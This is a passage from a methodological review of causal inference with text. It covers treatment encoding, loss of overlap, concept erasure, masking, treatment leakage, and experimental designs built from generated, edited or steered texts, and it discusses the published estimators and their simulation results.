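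Nobody knows $R$ exactly, but no classifier can have a lower error rate, so any classifier's error rate on new texts gives an upper limit on $R$. The bound works in one direction only, because an $R$ well above zero does not guarantee that most texts have a counterpart. If 40 per cent of the texts had a score of 0.5 and the rest had scores of 0 or 1, $R$ would be 0.2, but 60 per cent of the texts would have no counterpart.

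It is acceptable for the vector to predict the treatment to some extent, because confounders predict it too. In the invented set of 200 complaints, 80 per cent of mortgage complaints and 20 per cent of credit card complaints were polite, so someone who knew only the subject would guess politeness wrongly 20 per cent of the time. If politeness can be predicted from the vector with an error rate of 2 per cent, the vector must contain more information about politeness than the subject does. An error rate of 40 per cent would mean that the vector had lost some of the information about the subject.

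The two error rates can be about equal even when the representation has not captured the confounding faithfully, contrary to what Neubrander and colleagues say. A representation that consists only of the politeness label, with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, would also have an error rate of 20 per cent, but adjusting for it would not remove the confounding by subject.

### A benchmark with real arguments

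In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing estimators handle this problem. They had people write political arguments with or without intellectual humility, and had others edit each argument to change only its humility. Readers then rated how aggressive, informative or persuasive each argument was, among other things. The paired versions gave a trustworthy estimate of humility's true effect on these ratings.

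The researchers then created confounding by making an argument's chance of entering the sample depend on how respectful readers had found it, and by raising the ratings of respectful arguments and lowering those of disrespectful ones. They also added an effect of humility, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each of six ratings. Respectfulness is an awkward confounder because the researchers' definition of humility includes respect for other people's views.

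The raw difference in means was wrong for every rating, and adjusting for the topic did not help. TextCause, which predicts outcomes with two heads on one language model, estimated effects near zero. The TI-estimator, which adds a propensity score based on the two predictions, gave estimates close to the raw difference. A much simpler method, propensity weighting based on word counts, recovered the effect almost every time, but predicting the outcome from the same word counts did not.

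Tierney and colleagues blame treatment encoding. They argue that if TextCause had only missed the confounders, its estimates would have resembled the raw difference. An effect of zero suggests that the vectors revealed the humility, so both heads could predict the same outcome for each text. For the TI-estimator, their evidence is that some propensity scores were exactly 0 or 1 in every run. They had to discard or cap the extreme scores to get an estimate.

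| Rating | TI-estimator: scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | Word counts: scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67% | 83% |
| Articulate | 79% | 83% |
| Enjoyable to talk to | 71% | 83% |
| Informative | 77% | 83% |
| Persuasive to the reader | 85% | 83% |
| Persuasive to others | 83% | 83% |

These figures come from one run per rating and support the explanation only weakly. For the two ratings of persuasiveness, the TI-estimator had at least as much overlap as the word counts but still failed. The method used for the propensity scores may also matter. Tierney and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and fully grown trees in effect copy the labels of the nearest texts. If each score were the average label of the three nearest texts, and half of the texts were humble, a quarter of the scores would be exactly 0 or 1 by chance. The more likely problem,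 which Tierney and colleagues also suggest, is that the two predictions did not capture the respectfulness.

Tierney and colleagues found that TextCause's published code rewarded the network for predicting the treatment, contrary to the original article, and they kept this reward. It directly trains the network to encode humility. Neubrander and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the benchmark, describe the same code as giving that reward no weight. In their simulations, TextCause's estimates tracked the raw difference and did not go to zero. If both descriptions are right about what each team ran, the null effects in the benchmark may come from the extra reward rather than from learning to predict outcomes.

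The experiment did not compare models of different sizes, although the benchmark's subtitle is about whether a language model can be "too large". Both estimators use DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters and is small by current standards. The data contain 1,682 different arguments on three topics, and the networks learned from only half of each sample, so they may have failed because they had too little data. The benchmark does show that two published estimators, as implemented, failed on a problem that word counts could solve. The case against larger models rests on the bound, which does not depend on the benchmark. Under that bound, the better a model's vectors reveal the property, the less overlap there can be.

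### Removing the words that define the property

Neubrander and colleagues propose to delete the words that define the treatment before computing any representation. Let $X^-$ be the text that remains and $B$ the confounding properties. They assume

$$T\perp X^-\mid B,$$

which means that once we know the confounders, the remaining text contains no further information about the treatment. The propensity score given any summary of $X^-$ is then an average of the propensity scores given $B$. If the subject of a complaint leaves the chance of politeness between 20 and 80 per cent, so does every summary of the remaining text, however rich.

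The assumption is plausible when a word list defines the treatment, but much less plausible for praise or politeness in general. Deleting "excellent" from a review may leave "couldn't stop listening", which still praises the music. Similarly, *CausaLM* notes that a classifier will probably still recognise which politician an article is about after the name is deleted.

Neubrander and colleagues first tested deletion on artificial documents made from 20 topics, with word frequencies modelled on news articles. One topic marked the treated documents and another the untreated ones. The true effect was 0.5, and the raw difference overestimated it by 0.110. The table gives the average bias over 1,000 simulations.

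| Representation | Propensity weighting | Outcome regression | Both combined | Scores outside 0.1–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| Topics after deletion | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| All topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |

With all the topics included, there was practically no overlap, and weighting was nearly useless. Outcome regression still did fairly well because the simulated outcomes were a linear function of the topics, so a linear regression could extrapolate correctly. With real readers, the form of that function is unknown.

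LEACE, in the last row, is a standard method for erasing a concept from vectors. It applies a linear projection after which no linear classifier can predict the concept. Overlap becomes almost perfect, but the bias is exactly that of the raw difference. To see why, take a linear regression that adjusts for a representation $b$. Its estimate is

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0)-\gamma\cdot(\bar b_1-\bar b_0),$$

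where the bars are averages for texts with and without the property, and $\gamma$ describes how the outcome varies with $b$. The last term is the correction for confounding. LEACE makes the two average vectors equal, so the correction is zero whatever $\gamma$ is.

In the 200 complaints, let $b$ be 1 for a mortgage and 0 for a credit card. Its average is 0.8 among polite complaints and 0.2 among rude ones. The only linear way to make these averages equal is to give every complaint the same number, which erases the subject. The estimated effect of politeness goes back to −12 points, although the true effect is +15. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so a method that removes everything predictive removes them too. (LEACE leaves non-linear traces, which a more flexible adjustment might still use.)

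Feldman and colleagues face a milder version of this difficulty because they control the treatment, which leaves less confounding to adjust for. They use a language model to write comments in which one feature is stronger or weaker, then subtract the part of each comment's vector that the feature's strength predicts. They report much better estimates than with the full vectors. But if strengthening the feature also makes comments longer, the subtraction removes that difference in length from the vector, and the adjustment can no longer correct for it.

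### Masking for language models

Deleting words breaks up sentences, which affects how a language model processes them. Neubrander and colleagues therefore replace the listed words with a mask marker while they train DistilBERT. They use the original texts when they estimate the effect, because the marker itself reveals the treatment if positive reviews contain a listed word and neutral ones contain none. A network trained without the listed words should have learned no shortcut from them, but DistilBERT's earlier training weakens this argument because it included words like "loved" many times. The researchers also penalize propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9.

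They tested the method on about 13,500 reviews of health products, with simulated outcomes. The table gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variability, over 100 simulations.

| Method | Yes-or-no outcome, weak confounding | Yes-or-no outcome, strong confounding | Numerical outcome, weak confounding | Numerical outcome, strong confounding | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
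| Raw difference | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.06 | |
| TextCause | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.78 | |
| TI-estimator, scores capped | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 2–6% |
| Masking and penalty | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 87–98% |
| Masking only | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 16–27% |
| Penalty only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 76–91% |

Here the evidence for treatment encoding is much stronger than in the benchmark. At least 85 per cent of the TI-estimator's propensity scores were exactly 0 or 1. Masking clearly helped with yes-or-no outcomes, but with numerical outcomes and strong confounding, the TI-estimator did equally well despite having almost no overlap.

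The share of propensity scores in the middle range is a poor guide to accuracy. Masking alone left only about a fifth of the scores in that range, yet it was at least as accurate as masking with the penalty in three of the four settings. A propensity score that ignored the text would also put every review in the range, because 87 per cent of the reviews were positive and each would score 0.87.

The test also favours masking because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked reviews, so masking could not remove any of them. In real texts, a defining word may carry other information. For example, "delicious" is praise, but it also shows that the product is food.

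They then applied the method to 8,000 complaints to the consumer bureau, to test whether hedging ("I think", "perhaps") affects the chance of a timely response. Companies answered hedged complaints in time 3.3 percentage points less often than unhedged ones. With masking, the estimate was −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. TextCause gave −2.2, with an interval from −4.6 to −0.5, and the TI-estimator gave −1.7 or 0.3, depending on how the researchers treated extreme scores. The intervals overlap too much to show which method is right.

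### Treatments outside the text

The problem also arises in studies where the text is a confounder and the treatment is something else, such as a loan or a drug. Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference*, call it treatment leakage. One of their applications is the effect of International Monetary Fund programmes on child mortality. A report on a country's economy can stand in for conditions that nobody recorded, but it may also mention the programme. Daoud and colleagues note that leakage can occur even in documents written before the programme, because these may refer to what is about to happen.

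Their remedy is distillation, or removing the parts of the text that reveal the treatment. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) had already reported simulations in which leakage severely biased the estimates and distillation reduced the bias. It also raised the possibility of not adjusting for the text at all if leakage is high and distillation is impossible. In the later work, Daoud and colleagues found that moderate distillation worked best, while very strict distillation made the estimates less precise.

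Distillation assumes that the revealing passages can be separated from the informative ones. This is easier for a loan than for politeness. An analyst can cut the sentence that announces the loan and keep the paragraphs on unemployment, but the sentence that makes a complaint polite may also describe what went wrong.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) addresses a related problem that arises even when the text reveals nothing improper. With thousands of irrelevant words and a limited number of patients, some words will occur only among the treated by chance. The estimated propensity scores then become extreme even though the true ones are moderate. Unlike treatment encoding, this problem shrinks as the sample grows.

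Their method trains a network to select a few words that predict both the treatment and the outcome. To avoid discarding confounders, it checks whether the part of the treatment that these words fail to predict is related to the part of the outcome they fail to predict. If the words capture all the confounding, the two parts should be unrelated. Finding no relationship does not prove that the selection is complete.

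They tested it on notes about intensive-care patients with sepsis, using simulated treatments and outcomes. DragonNet and CausalBERT are earlier networks that use all the words.

| | DragonNet | CausalBERT | Selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outside 0.03–0.97 | 28.9% | 31.0% | 10.7% |
| Mean error, propensity weighting | 1.19 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Mean error, outcome regression | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
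| Mean error, both combined | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Selecting words helped most where the estimate depends most on propensity scores. The share of extreme scores was 17.4 per cent without the check for missed confounders, and 29.6 per cent without either the check or the pressure to select few words. But outcome regression was more accurate than weighting for all three methods, and two other networks that estimate no propensity scores had mean errors of only 0.14. The combined estimates' 95 per cent intervals, however, contained the truth in 85 to 90 per cent of the runs, compared with 10 to 17 per cent for outcome regression.

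The method would fail if the treatment were a property of the text, such as praise. The network would select the words that best predict praise, which are the words of praise themselves. These words would predict the treatment perfectly and leave no part of it unexplained, so the check would find no relation and would not detect the failure.

Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, work on uplift models, which predict who will respond most to an intervention. An online retailer, for example, uses product descriptions to predict which products will sell better at a discount. If someone adds "clearance" to a description after deciding on the discount, the word reveals the discount and the model can use it as a shortcut. Feng and colleagues penalise the model more when a small classifier can better predict the discount from the model's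 internal representation.

In one test, Feng and colleagues added an artificial variable that revealed the treatment, and they changed the variable's relationship to the outcome between training and evaluation. The penalty raised the ranking score from −0.066 to 0.113, where random ranking scores about zero. Weight decay, a general way to keep a network simple, gave −0.075. Without the artificial variable, a similar test found almost no effect of the penalty (−0.001). They warn that the variable still revealed the treatment during evaluation, so the higher score does not prove better causal rankings. On real product data, the penalty improved the ranking in four of five runs, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the estimated value of the resulting decisions hardly changed (7.10 against 7.15).

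Penalising all information about the treatment makes sense here because the retailer assigned discounts at random, so there are no confounders to preserve. In the complaints data, the same penalty would push the network to discard the subject, as LEACE does.

### Erasure as the intervention

All these researchers use erasure to prepare a variable to adjust for, and they estimate the effect itself by comparing real outcomes. *CausaLM*, the early method for explaining text classifiers, instead treats erasure as the intervention. It removes a concept from a model's representation and takes the change in the model's predictions as the estimated effect. This avoids the need for counterfactual texts, which language models could not yet write well when Feder and his co-authors developed the method.

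Their running example is a sentiment classifier for political commentary. They want to know how much it relies on adjectives, but writers choose different adjectives for different politicians. CausaLM therefore trains a second copy of BERT with two additional tasks. One is adversarial: a small classifier tries to predict the treated concept, the adjectives, from BERT's vectors, while BERT learns to make it fail. The other task works the normal way round, so that BERT's vectors continue to reveal a control concept, the politician. The estimated effect is

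$$\text{TReATE}=\big\lVert E[f(\phi(X))]-E[f(\phi^{C}(X))]\big\rVert_1,$$

where $\phi$ is the ordinary BERT, $\phi^C$ is the copy without the concept, and the bars mean that one adds up the absolute differences over all classes. If the average probabilities of three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is $0.2+0.1+0.3=0.6$.

The method came with four datasets for sentiment and mood classification, in which the concepts were adjectives, topics, gender and race. Three included counterfactual texts, which provided true effects to compare the estimates with. *CausaLM* reports that the altered BERT could be used to estimate these effects. An alternative method, which repeatedly projects out every direction from which a linear classifier can predict the concept, tended to overestimate them. It has no control concepts, so it also removes some of the information correlated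 with the treated concept.

If erasure leaves traces of the property, the social scientist still lacks overlap, while the explanation of the model understates the property's effect. If erasure also removes confounders, the social scientist is left with only the raw difference in outcomes, while the explanation includes the confounders' influence in the property's effect.

Even perfect erasure does not measure the same thing as changing the text. The restaurant classifier from before gave a score of 0.9 to reviews that praised both food and service (40 per cent of reviews), 0.4 to those that praised only the food (10 per cent), 0.6 to those that praised only the service (10 per cent) and 0.3 to those that praised neither (40 per cent). CausaLM alters BERT before the classifier learns its task, so a new classifier must learn from the altered vectors. Suppose these vectors keep the information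 about service but lose all information about food, and the new classifier predicts the average score of the reviews that now look alike. It gives 0.84 to reviews that praise the service and 0.32 to the others.

| Information erased | Average absolute change in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Food | 0.064 |
| Food and service | 0.26 |

The average treatment effect of praising the food is 0.20, about three times the change from perfect erasure. One reason is that the new classifier partly uses the service as a proxy for the food. Another is that erasure replaces a definite value with an average one, whereas an edit changes praise to no praise. The scores have to be compared text by text. The formula as printed averages them before subtracting, which would give zero in all three rows because the average is always 0.58.

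It is also hard to know when erasure is complete. The usual check is to train a classifier to predict the concept from the altered vectors, but if it fails, a better classifier might still succeed. Feng and colleagues say their penalty is likewise reliable only if its small classifier is good. Simulations by Neubrander and colleagues show how hard erasure can be while the defining words remain visible. Their training procedure adjusted the strength of the overlap penalty automatically, starting at 100. The strength fell in most runs when the words were masked, to a median of 78, but rose in every run when they were visible, to between 165 and 738.

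Control concepts protect only the properties that the researcher thinks to include. For example, if reviewers who praise the food also write longer reviews, adversarial training may remove information about length along with information about praise, and the estimate will then include the effect of length on the classifier.

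## Experiments with many versions of a text

Adjusting for a text's other properties is hard because, in existing texts, they tend to occur together with the property being studied. Researchers who write their own texts can prevent this by varying that property at random, independently of the others, or by producing each text both with and without it. The usual experiment, with one text per condition, does neither, so the property's effect can't be separated from the effect of any other difference between the two texts.

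### Half a million texts about Hong Kong

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Hong Kong Policy Act, which committed the United States to preserving Hong Kong's autonomy. Fong and Grimmer wanted to know whether learning of this commitment makes Americans more willing to support the 2019 protesters in Hong Kong. From speeches in Congress they collected six arguments that often accompany it: the protesters' bravery, their American flags, China's mistreatment of its citizens, the threat China poses to the United States, Hong Kong's economy and political system, and China's violation of its treaty with Britain. They then assembled each text at random from two or three arguments. The treated texts contained the commitment and one or two of these six.

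They also wrote every argument in many ways, with 100 versions of the commitment alone. In these versions, they either named the Act or called it only a bill. They dated it to 1992, to George H.W. Bush's presidency or just to "some time ago", and described it as protecting Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy or its right to govern itself. In all, 555,660 texts were possible. Each respondent read one and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

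The commitment raised agreement by 5.23 points in December 2019 (standard error 1.74, 1,983 respondents) and by 2.68 points in October 2020 (standard error 1.23, 2,072 respondents). None of the other six arguments had a statistically significant effect in either run. The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it may be due to chance.

The first run had a flaw, which Fong and Grimmer mention in a footnote. Only texts with the commitment could contain three arguments, so the longest texts all contained it. Their regression includes all seven arguments, and each coefficient measures the effect of adding that argument, including the effect of making the text longer. Length can't explain much of the 5.23 points, though, because the other six arguments also lengthen the text and their estimated effects average −0.6. In the second run, the number of arguments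 no longer depended on the commitment.

Having many versions of the text let Fong and Grimmer check a possible confounder they thought of afterwards. Many of the texts about the commitment mention a date around 1990, which might make the commitment seem venerable or out of date, or remind readers of a time when America was dominant. Fong and Grimmer recorded which texts contained such dates. Texts with dates were 24 percentage points more likely to contain the commitment in the first run and 22 points more likely in the second. They also drew 2.29 points more agreement in the first run and 1.32 points more in the second, with standard errors of 1.24 and 1.23. (Fong and Grimmer call the 2.29 significant, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level.) Adjusting for dates lowered the effect of the commitment to 4.74 points in the first run and 2.54 in the second.

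The adjustment was possible because some versions of the commitment include no date, while some of the other arguments include one, such as the argument that mentions the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. If every treated respondent had read the same sentence about 1992, answering the objection would have required a new experiment.

The effect of 5.23 points is an average over the wordings, the accompanying arguments and the order of the arguments. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, analysed the same responses sentence by sentence and found that the effect depends heavily on where in the text the commitment appears, so speeches that always open with it probably won't have the average effect.

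### Participants who edit one another's arguments

Fong and Grimmer could vary only the features they had thought of. Tierney and colleagues instead had participants write the texts for an experiment on intellectual humility, which later supplied their benchmark for estimators. They defined humility as respecting other people's views, considering counterarguments and admitting uncertainty. Writers produced 176 humble and 167 non-humble arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration. Other participants, the editors, made the humble arguments non-humble and the non-humble ones humble. They tried to change nothing else, and could copy and paste to preserve even the typing errors. This produced 1,830 texts, and 1,400 readers made a total of 6,994 evaluations of them.

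For each original argument $i$, let $\bar Y_{i1}$ be the average rating of its humble versions and $\bar Y_{i0}$ that of its non-humble versions. The estimate is the average difference over the $N$ originals:

$$\hat\tau=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar Y_{i1}-\bar Y_{i0}\big).$$

If the edits changed only the humility, all versions of an argument share the same other properties $b_i$. The expected difference for that argument is then $E[Y(1,b_i)-Y(0,b_i)]$, and averaging this over arguments gives the average treatment effect. Researchers don't have to name or measure $b_i$, but they must assign the texts to readers at random.

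Comparing versions within each argument matters when some arguments have more edits than others. Suppose readers rate a non-humble argument 4 for aggressiveness and each of its three humble edits 3. They rate a second argument, which was originally humble, 1 and its single non-humble edit 2. The plain averages are 2.5 for humble texts and 3 for non-humble ones, which puts the effect of humility at −0.5. The correct effect is −1, the difference between the humble and non-humble versions of each argument.

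| How well the description fits, on a five-point scale | Effect of humility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to the reader | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Author enjoyable to talk to | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Humility clearly makes an argument seem less aggressive. It also seems to make the argument less informative and less persuasive, but the evidence for that is weaker, because with six outcomes the two smaller effects would probably not remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Readers also rated how persuasive an argument was, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

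The result depends on the quality of the editing. In the published example, an argument for gun control keeps its colourful phrase "weapons of murder" after editing, but the demand for a law "immediately" becomes a demand for one "soon". If urgency is not part of humility, the edit changed urgency as well as humility.

Tierney and colleagues asked readers to rate the humility of the texts. They then dropped the edits that had changed humility in the wrong direction, and any originals left without an edit, which reduced the set to 1,682 texts. The ratings confirm that humility changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. Anyone can look for other differences by reading the versions side by side.

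A stock phrase may also account for part of the effect. The statements used to teach participants about humility included "I'm no expert, but from what I've seen", and the edited argument about guns also contains "I'm no expert". If many editors borrowed the phrase, the experiment partly measures how readers react to it. Counting how often the phrase appears in the texts would show how serious this problem is.

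### GenAI-Powered Inference

Editing and random assembly can both introduce unintended differences between texts. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) therefore combine texts produced by a language model with statistical adjustment, a method they call GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI).

In Imai and Nakamura's main example, the texts are biographies of politicians and the treatment is a military background. Llama 3, an open language model, either writes a biography from a prompt or repeats an existing one word for word. The researcher saves the model's internal representation $R$ of each text, and respondents read randomly assigned biographies and rate the candidates. If the model always chooses its most likely next word, the full representation completely determines the text, so it must contain everything in the text that could affect a reader.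 In practice, Imai and Nakamura keep only the 4,096 numbers for the last word or word fragment as an approximation.

A representation that determines the text also determines whether it mentions the army, so adjusting for all of $R$ destroys overlap. Imai and Nakamura adjust instead for a function of it, $f(R)$, which they call a deconfounder. It has to satisfy

$$E[Y\mid T,f(R)]=E[Y\mid T,R],$$

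which means that once we know the treatment and the deconfounder, the rest of the representation does not help to predict the response. The average treatment effect is then

$$\text{ATE}=E\big[E[Y\mid T=1,f(R)]-E[Y\mid T=0,f(R)]\big].$$

The crucial assumption is separability. Under this assumption, the response depends on the text only through the treatment and some confounding properties, these properties don't determine the treatment, and someone could change the treatment without changing them.

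Imai and Nakamura's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) illustrate separability with two small sets of sentences. In the first, the treatment is a male pronoun and the confounder is the word "lawyer" or "doctor". Two thirds of the sentences about these professions have a male pronoun, compared with one third of the others. Separability holds despite this correlation, because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession. In the second set, the treatment is the title "Mr." and the confounder is a male pronoun. Separability fails because changing "Mr." to "Mrs." often forces a change from "he" to "she".

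Defining the treatment more broadly sometimes solves the problem. In the second set, one could count the title and the pronoun as a single property. Nakamura and Imai give the example of a passage's ideology, which nobody can change without also changing its rhetoric, framing and content. They include those changes in the treatment, but then the estimate no longer shows which of them affected the reader.

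To find the deconfounder, a neural network condenses the 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and passes them to two heads, which predict the response with and without the treatment. The network learns only from errors in its predicted responses. A separate model then estimates the propensity score from the deconfounder, and double machine learning combines this score with the predicted responses. The TI-estimator of Gui and Veitch is similar, but it estimates the propensity score from the two predicted responses instead of a deconfounder.

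Imai and Nakamura argue that training the network only on the responses keeps the treatment out of the deconfounder, since words that matter only because they signal a military background do not help either of its heads predict the responses. But no step removes such words, and the deconfounder's 2,048 numbers could easily encode them. Moderate propensity scores could therefore mean either that the treatment is absent from the deconfounder or that the propensity model failed to detect it.

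A test of the method used 4,000 generated biographies with simulated ratings and a true effect between 10 and 20 points. The treatment and a confounder were defined by two topics that share most of their typical words, in order to break separability.

| Separable? | Confounding | Bias, raw difference | Bias, GPI | Bias, TI-estimator | Coverage, GPI | Coverage, TI-estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
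| Yes | Weak | 3.61 | −0.33 | 0.58 | 94% | 93% |
| Yes | Moderate | 7.95 | −1.07 | 2.09 | 95% | 92% |
| Yes | Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 208 | 88% | 26% |
| No | Weak | 2.20 | 3.23 | 6.18 | 0% | 5% |
| No | Moderate | 4.39 | 6.70 | 12.1 | 0% | 6% |
| No | Strong | 44.0 | 76.3 | 207 | 0% | 26% |

GPI removes most of the bias when separability holds, but is worse than no adjustment when separability fails. Even with separability, the estimates under strong confounding are of little use because the average confidence interval is 113 points wide. In this comparison, Imai and Nakamura also trained the TI-estimator's network to predict the treatment, which may have made its results worse.

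Imai and Nakamura then applied GPI to the real ratings of politicians' biographies that Fong and Grimmer had collected. They estimated that a military background, defined by the words "military", "veteran" and "army", raised ratings by 4.85 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 1.90 to 8.58. TextCause gave an estimate of −4.28, and the TI-estimator gave an implausible 45.71. The GPI estimate is plausible, since Fong and Grimmer's estimates for two military properties were only somewhat lower. Its precision is less certain, because only 362 of the 5,291 ratings concern a treated biography, covering about 85 different biographies, and the method treats the ratings as independent.

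The Hong Kong texts provide a better test, because there the experimental design already gives a trustworthy answer.

| Method | December 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the seven arguments | 5.23 | 2.68 |
| GPI | 6.18 | 2.04 |
| TextCause | 26.59 | 1.68 |
| TI-estimator | 24.36 | 2.81 |

GPI's estimates were close in both runs, although its interval for the second includes zero. The test shows that GPI does not distort the results of a sound experiment, whereas the other two methods did in the first run. Because the random assembly left little confounding to remove, the test does not show how well GPI would correct for confounding in a poorly designed experiment.

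GPI, at least as published in 2026, assumes that the confounders have far fewer dimensions than the whole text. Tierney and colleagues object that it requires them to have fewer dimensions than the treatment, which nobody can verify inside a language model. That requirement would be unworkable, since the treatment is a single yes or no, but GPI does not impose it. A milder form of the objection still stands, because nobody can verify that the deconfounder captures everything that matters.

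Imai and Nakamura suggest looking for propensity scores near 0 or 1. They also suggest computing a score between 0 and 1 that measures how far the ranges of the deconfounder differ between texts with and without the treatment. This score was 0.10 for GPI on the biographies and 0.41 for the older methods. Neither check can reveal a confounder that the deconfounder has missed.

The remaining check is to have a person or a language model edit texts so that only the treatment changes, collect new ratings, and see whether GPI gives the same estimate. This is the most direct test of separability, but a researcher who has such edits and their ratings could estimate the effect as Tierney and colleagues do and would have little need for GPI.

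The supplement also covers readers who overlook the property. If a military background raises ratings by 4 points on average, and raises the share of readers who perceive one from 5 to 85 per cent, the effect among readers whose perception it changes is $4/0.8=5$ points. This instrumental variable estimate assumes that the text never makes a reader less likely to perceive a military background, and that the background has no effect on readers whose perception stays the same. Imai and Nakamura concede that people may react to something without noticing it.

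### Steering a language model

A prompt gives only loose control over how strongly a text expresses a property. Feldman and colleagues intervene inside the language model instead. They start with the features that a sparse autoencoder links to labels such as civil and uncivil, then pick by hand those that make sense as hypotheses, such as a feature for insults.

Next, the language model replies to a comment while the researchers strengthen the chosen feature. At each word they change the model's internal activity $a$ to

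$$a'=a+\alpha\lVert a\rVert w,$$

where $w$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Multiplying by the size of $a$ keeps the push in proportion to the activity already there.

One of their examples shows why the resulting texts still need adjustment. A resident asks a city council to ban leaf blowers. With $\alpha=0$, the reply warmly supports the ban. At 0.2 it is still polite but opposes the ban. At 0.5 it is insulting and only half coherent. A reader who disliked the last reply might object to the insults, the position on leaf blowers or the poor prose. The change of position may be an accident of this example, but a researcher can't assume that such accidents cancel out.

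Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for a vector that summarises each reply, after removing information about the treatment. In their main version, called residualisation, they predict each number in the vector from the treatment and subtract the prediction. For example, if one number averages 0.8 in replies where the feature is strong and 0.2 where it is weak, a value of 0.9 in the first group and a value of 0.3 in the second both become 0.1, so the two replies can be compared. A simpler version drops the direction in which the vectors vary most, because that direction contains much of the information about the treatment for features that respond well to steering.

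They also prove that the remaining bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference in other properties that remains between strong and weak replies after adjustment, and $L$ is the most that the response can change per unit of that difference. If the replies still differ by 10 words in length, and each word can change the response by at most 0.02 points, the bias is at most 0.4. The proof in fact gives a bound half as large. Nobody can observe $L$ or $\delta$ directly.

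For the tests, the researchers steered replies to 300 texts from each of three collections, using three language models and 25 strengths per feature, which produced 607,500 replies. They compared the 20% of replies in which the feature was strongest with the 20% in which it was weakest. They simulated the outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the bias for features that responded reasonably well to steering.

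| Language model | Full vectors | Treatment subtracted | Main direction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Adjusting for the full vectors produced an error almost as large as the effect, and both corrections removed about two thirds or more of that error. Subtraction sometimes failed completely for features that responded poorly to steering. With Qwen, its average bias was 379, compared with 0.8 for dropping the main direction.

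The simulation favours subtraction because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the vectors after removing the treatment. Those vectors have nearly the same average in both groups, so when the outcome depends on them linearly, there is almost no confounding and a plain difference in means would have worked. Feldman and colleagues compare their corrections only with adjustment for the full vectors. The results show that this adjustment makes the estimates much worse, but not that residualisation would correct for a change of position on leaf blowers, which the subtraction may remove along with the insults.

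### When a model reads the versions

These designs are much more powerful when a model reads the texts instead of people. The two Hong Kong runs together had 4,055 respondents, who read less than 1 per cent of the possible texts. A classifier can score all 555,660, so the researcher can compute the exact average effect over all of them, and also for each of the 100 wordings, each position and each accompanying argument.

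The analysis is simple for the restaurant classifier. If the researcher writes equal numbers of reviews for each combination of food and service, the raw difference for praise of the food is $(0.9+0.4)/2-(0.6+0.3)/2=0.20$, which equals the average treatment effect. Reweighting the same four scores gives the effect for any other mix of reviews.

When the reader is a neural network, there is also no risk that the internal representation is missing a confounder, because the network's last layer contains everything its score depends on. With human readers, GPI depends on Llama's vectors containing whatever influences voters.

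Separability, however, becomes harder to defend, because a classifier's last layer may contain little more than the score itself. Suppose $f(R)$ is the score, 0.9 for a review that praises food and service and 0.6 for one that praises only the service. This satisfies the equation for a deconfounder, but adjusting for it makes the estimated effect of praising the food zero. Only the separability requirement rules it out, because the score changes when the praise does. A network trained to predict noiseless scores could easily learn something like it. Earlier layers may separate food and service better, but this needs checking, since Wibisono and Wang's difficulty in separating style from content suggests that such separation isn't automatic.

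An editor's ability to change one property of a text without changing the rest depends on the text, and only partly on the reader. The reader does affect which other changes matter. People may barely notice whether a humble argument contains "I'm no expert" or "I could be wrong", while a classifier may react strongly to one of the phrases. The check that Imai and Nakamura consider expensive takes little effort here, because the new responses come from the model. If several people edit the same argument and the score changes by very different amounts, the effect depends on wording that the property's definition doesn't specify.

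A more serious problem is that the new texts may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Randomly assembled arguments can have abrupt transitions, and heavily steered replies can become incoherent. Feldman and colleagues use another language model to discard incoherent texts. This keeps the texts readable, but it doesn't show that they resemble what a particular classifier normally receives. Researchers can test this by training a second classifier to distinguish the constructed texts from ordinary ones. If it does so easily, they should find out which features distinguish the constructed texts and whether the model being explained responds to those features. With steered texts, they can also compare the effect at low and high strengths. If the effect jumps suddenly at the strength where the prose starts to become incoherent, the incoherence is probably the cause.

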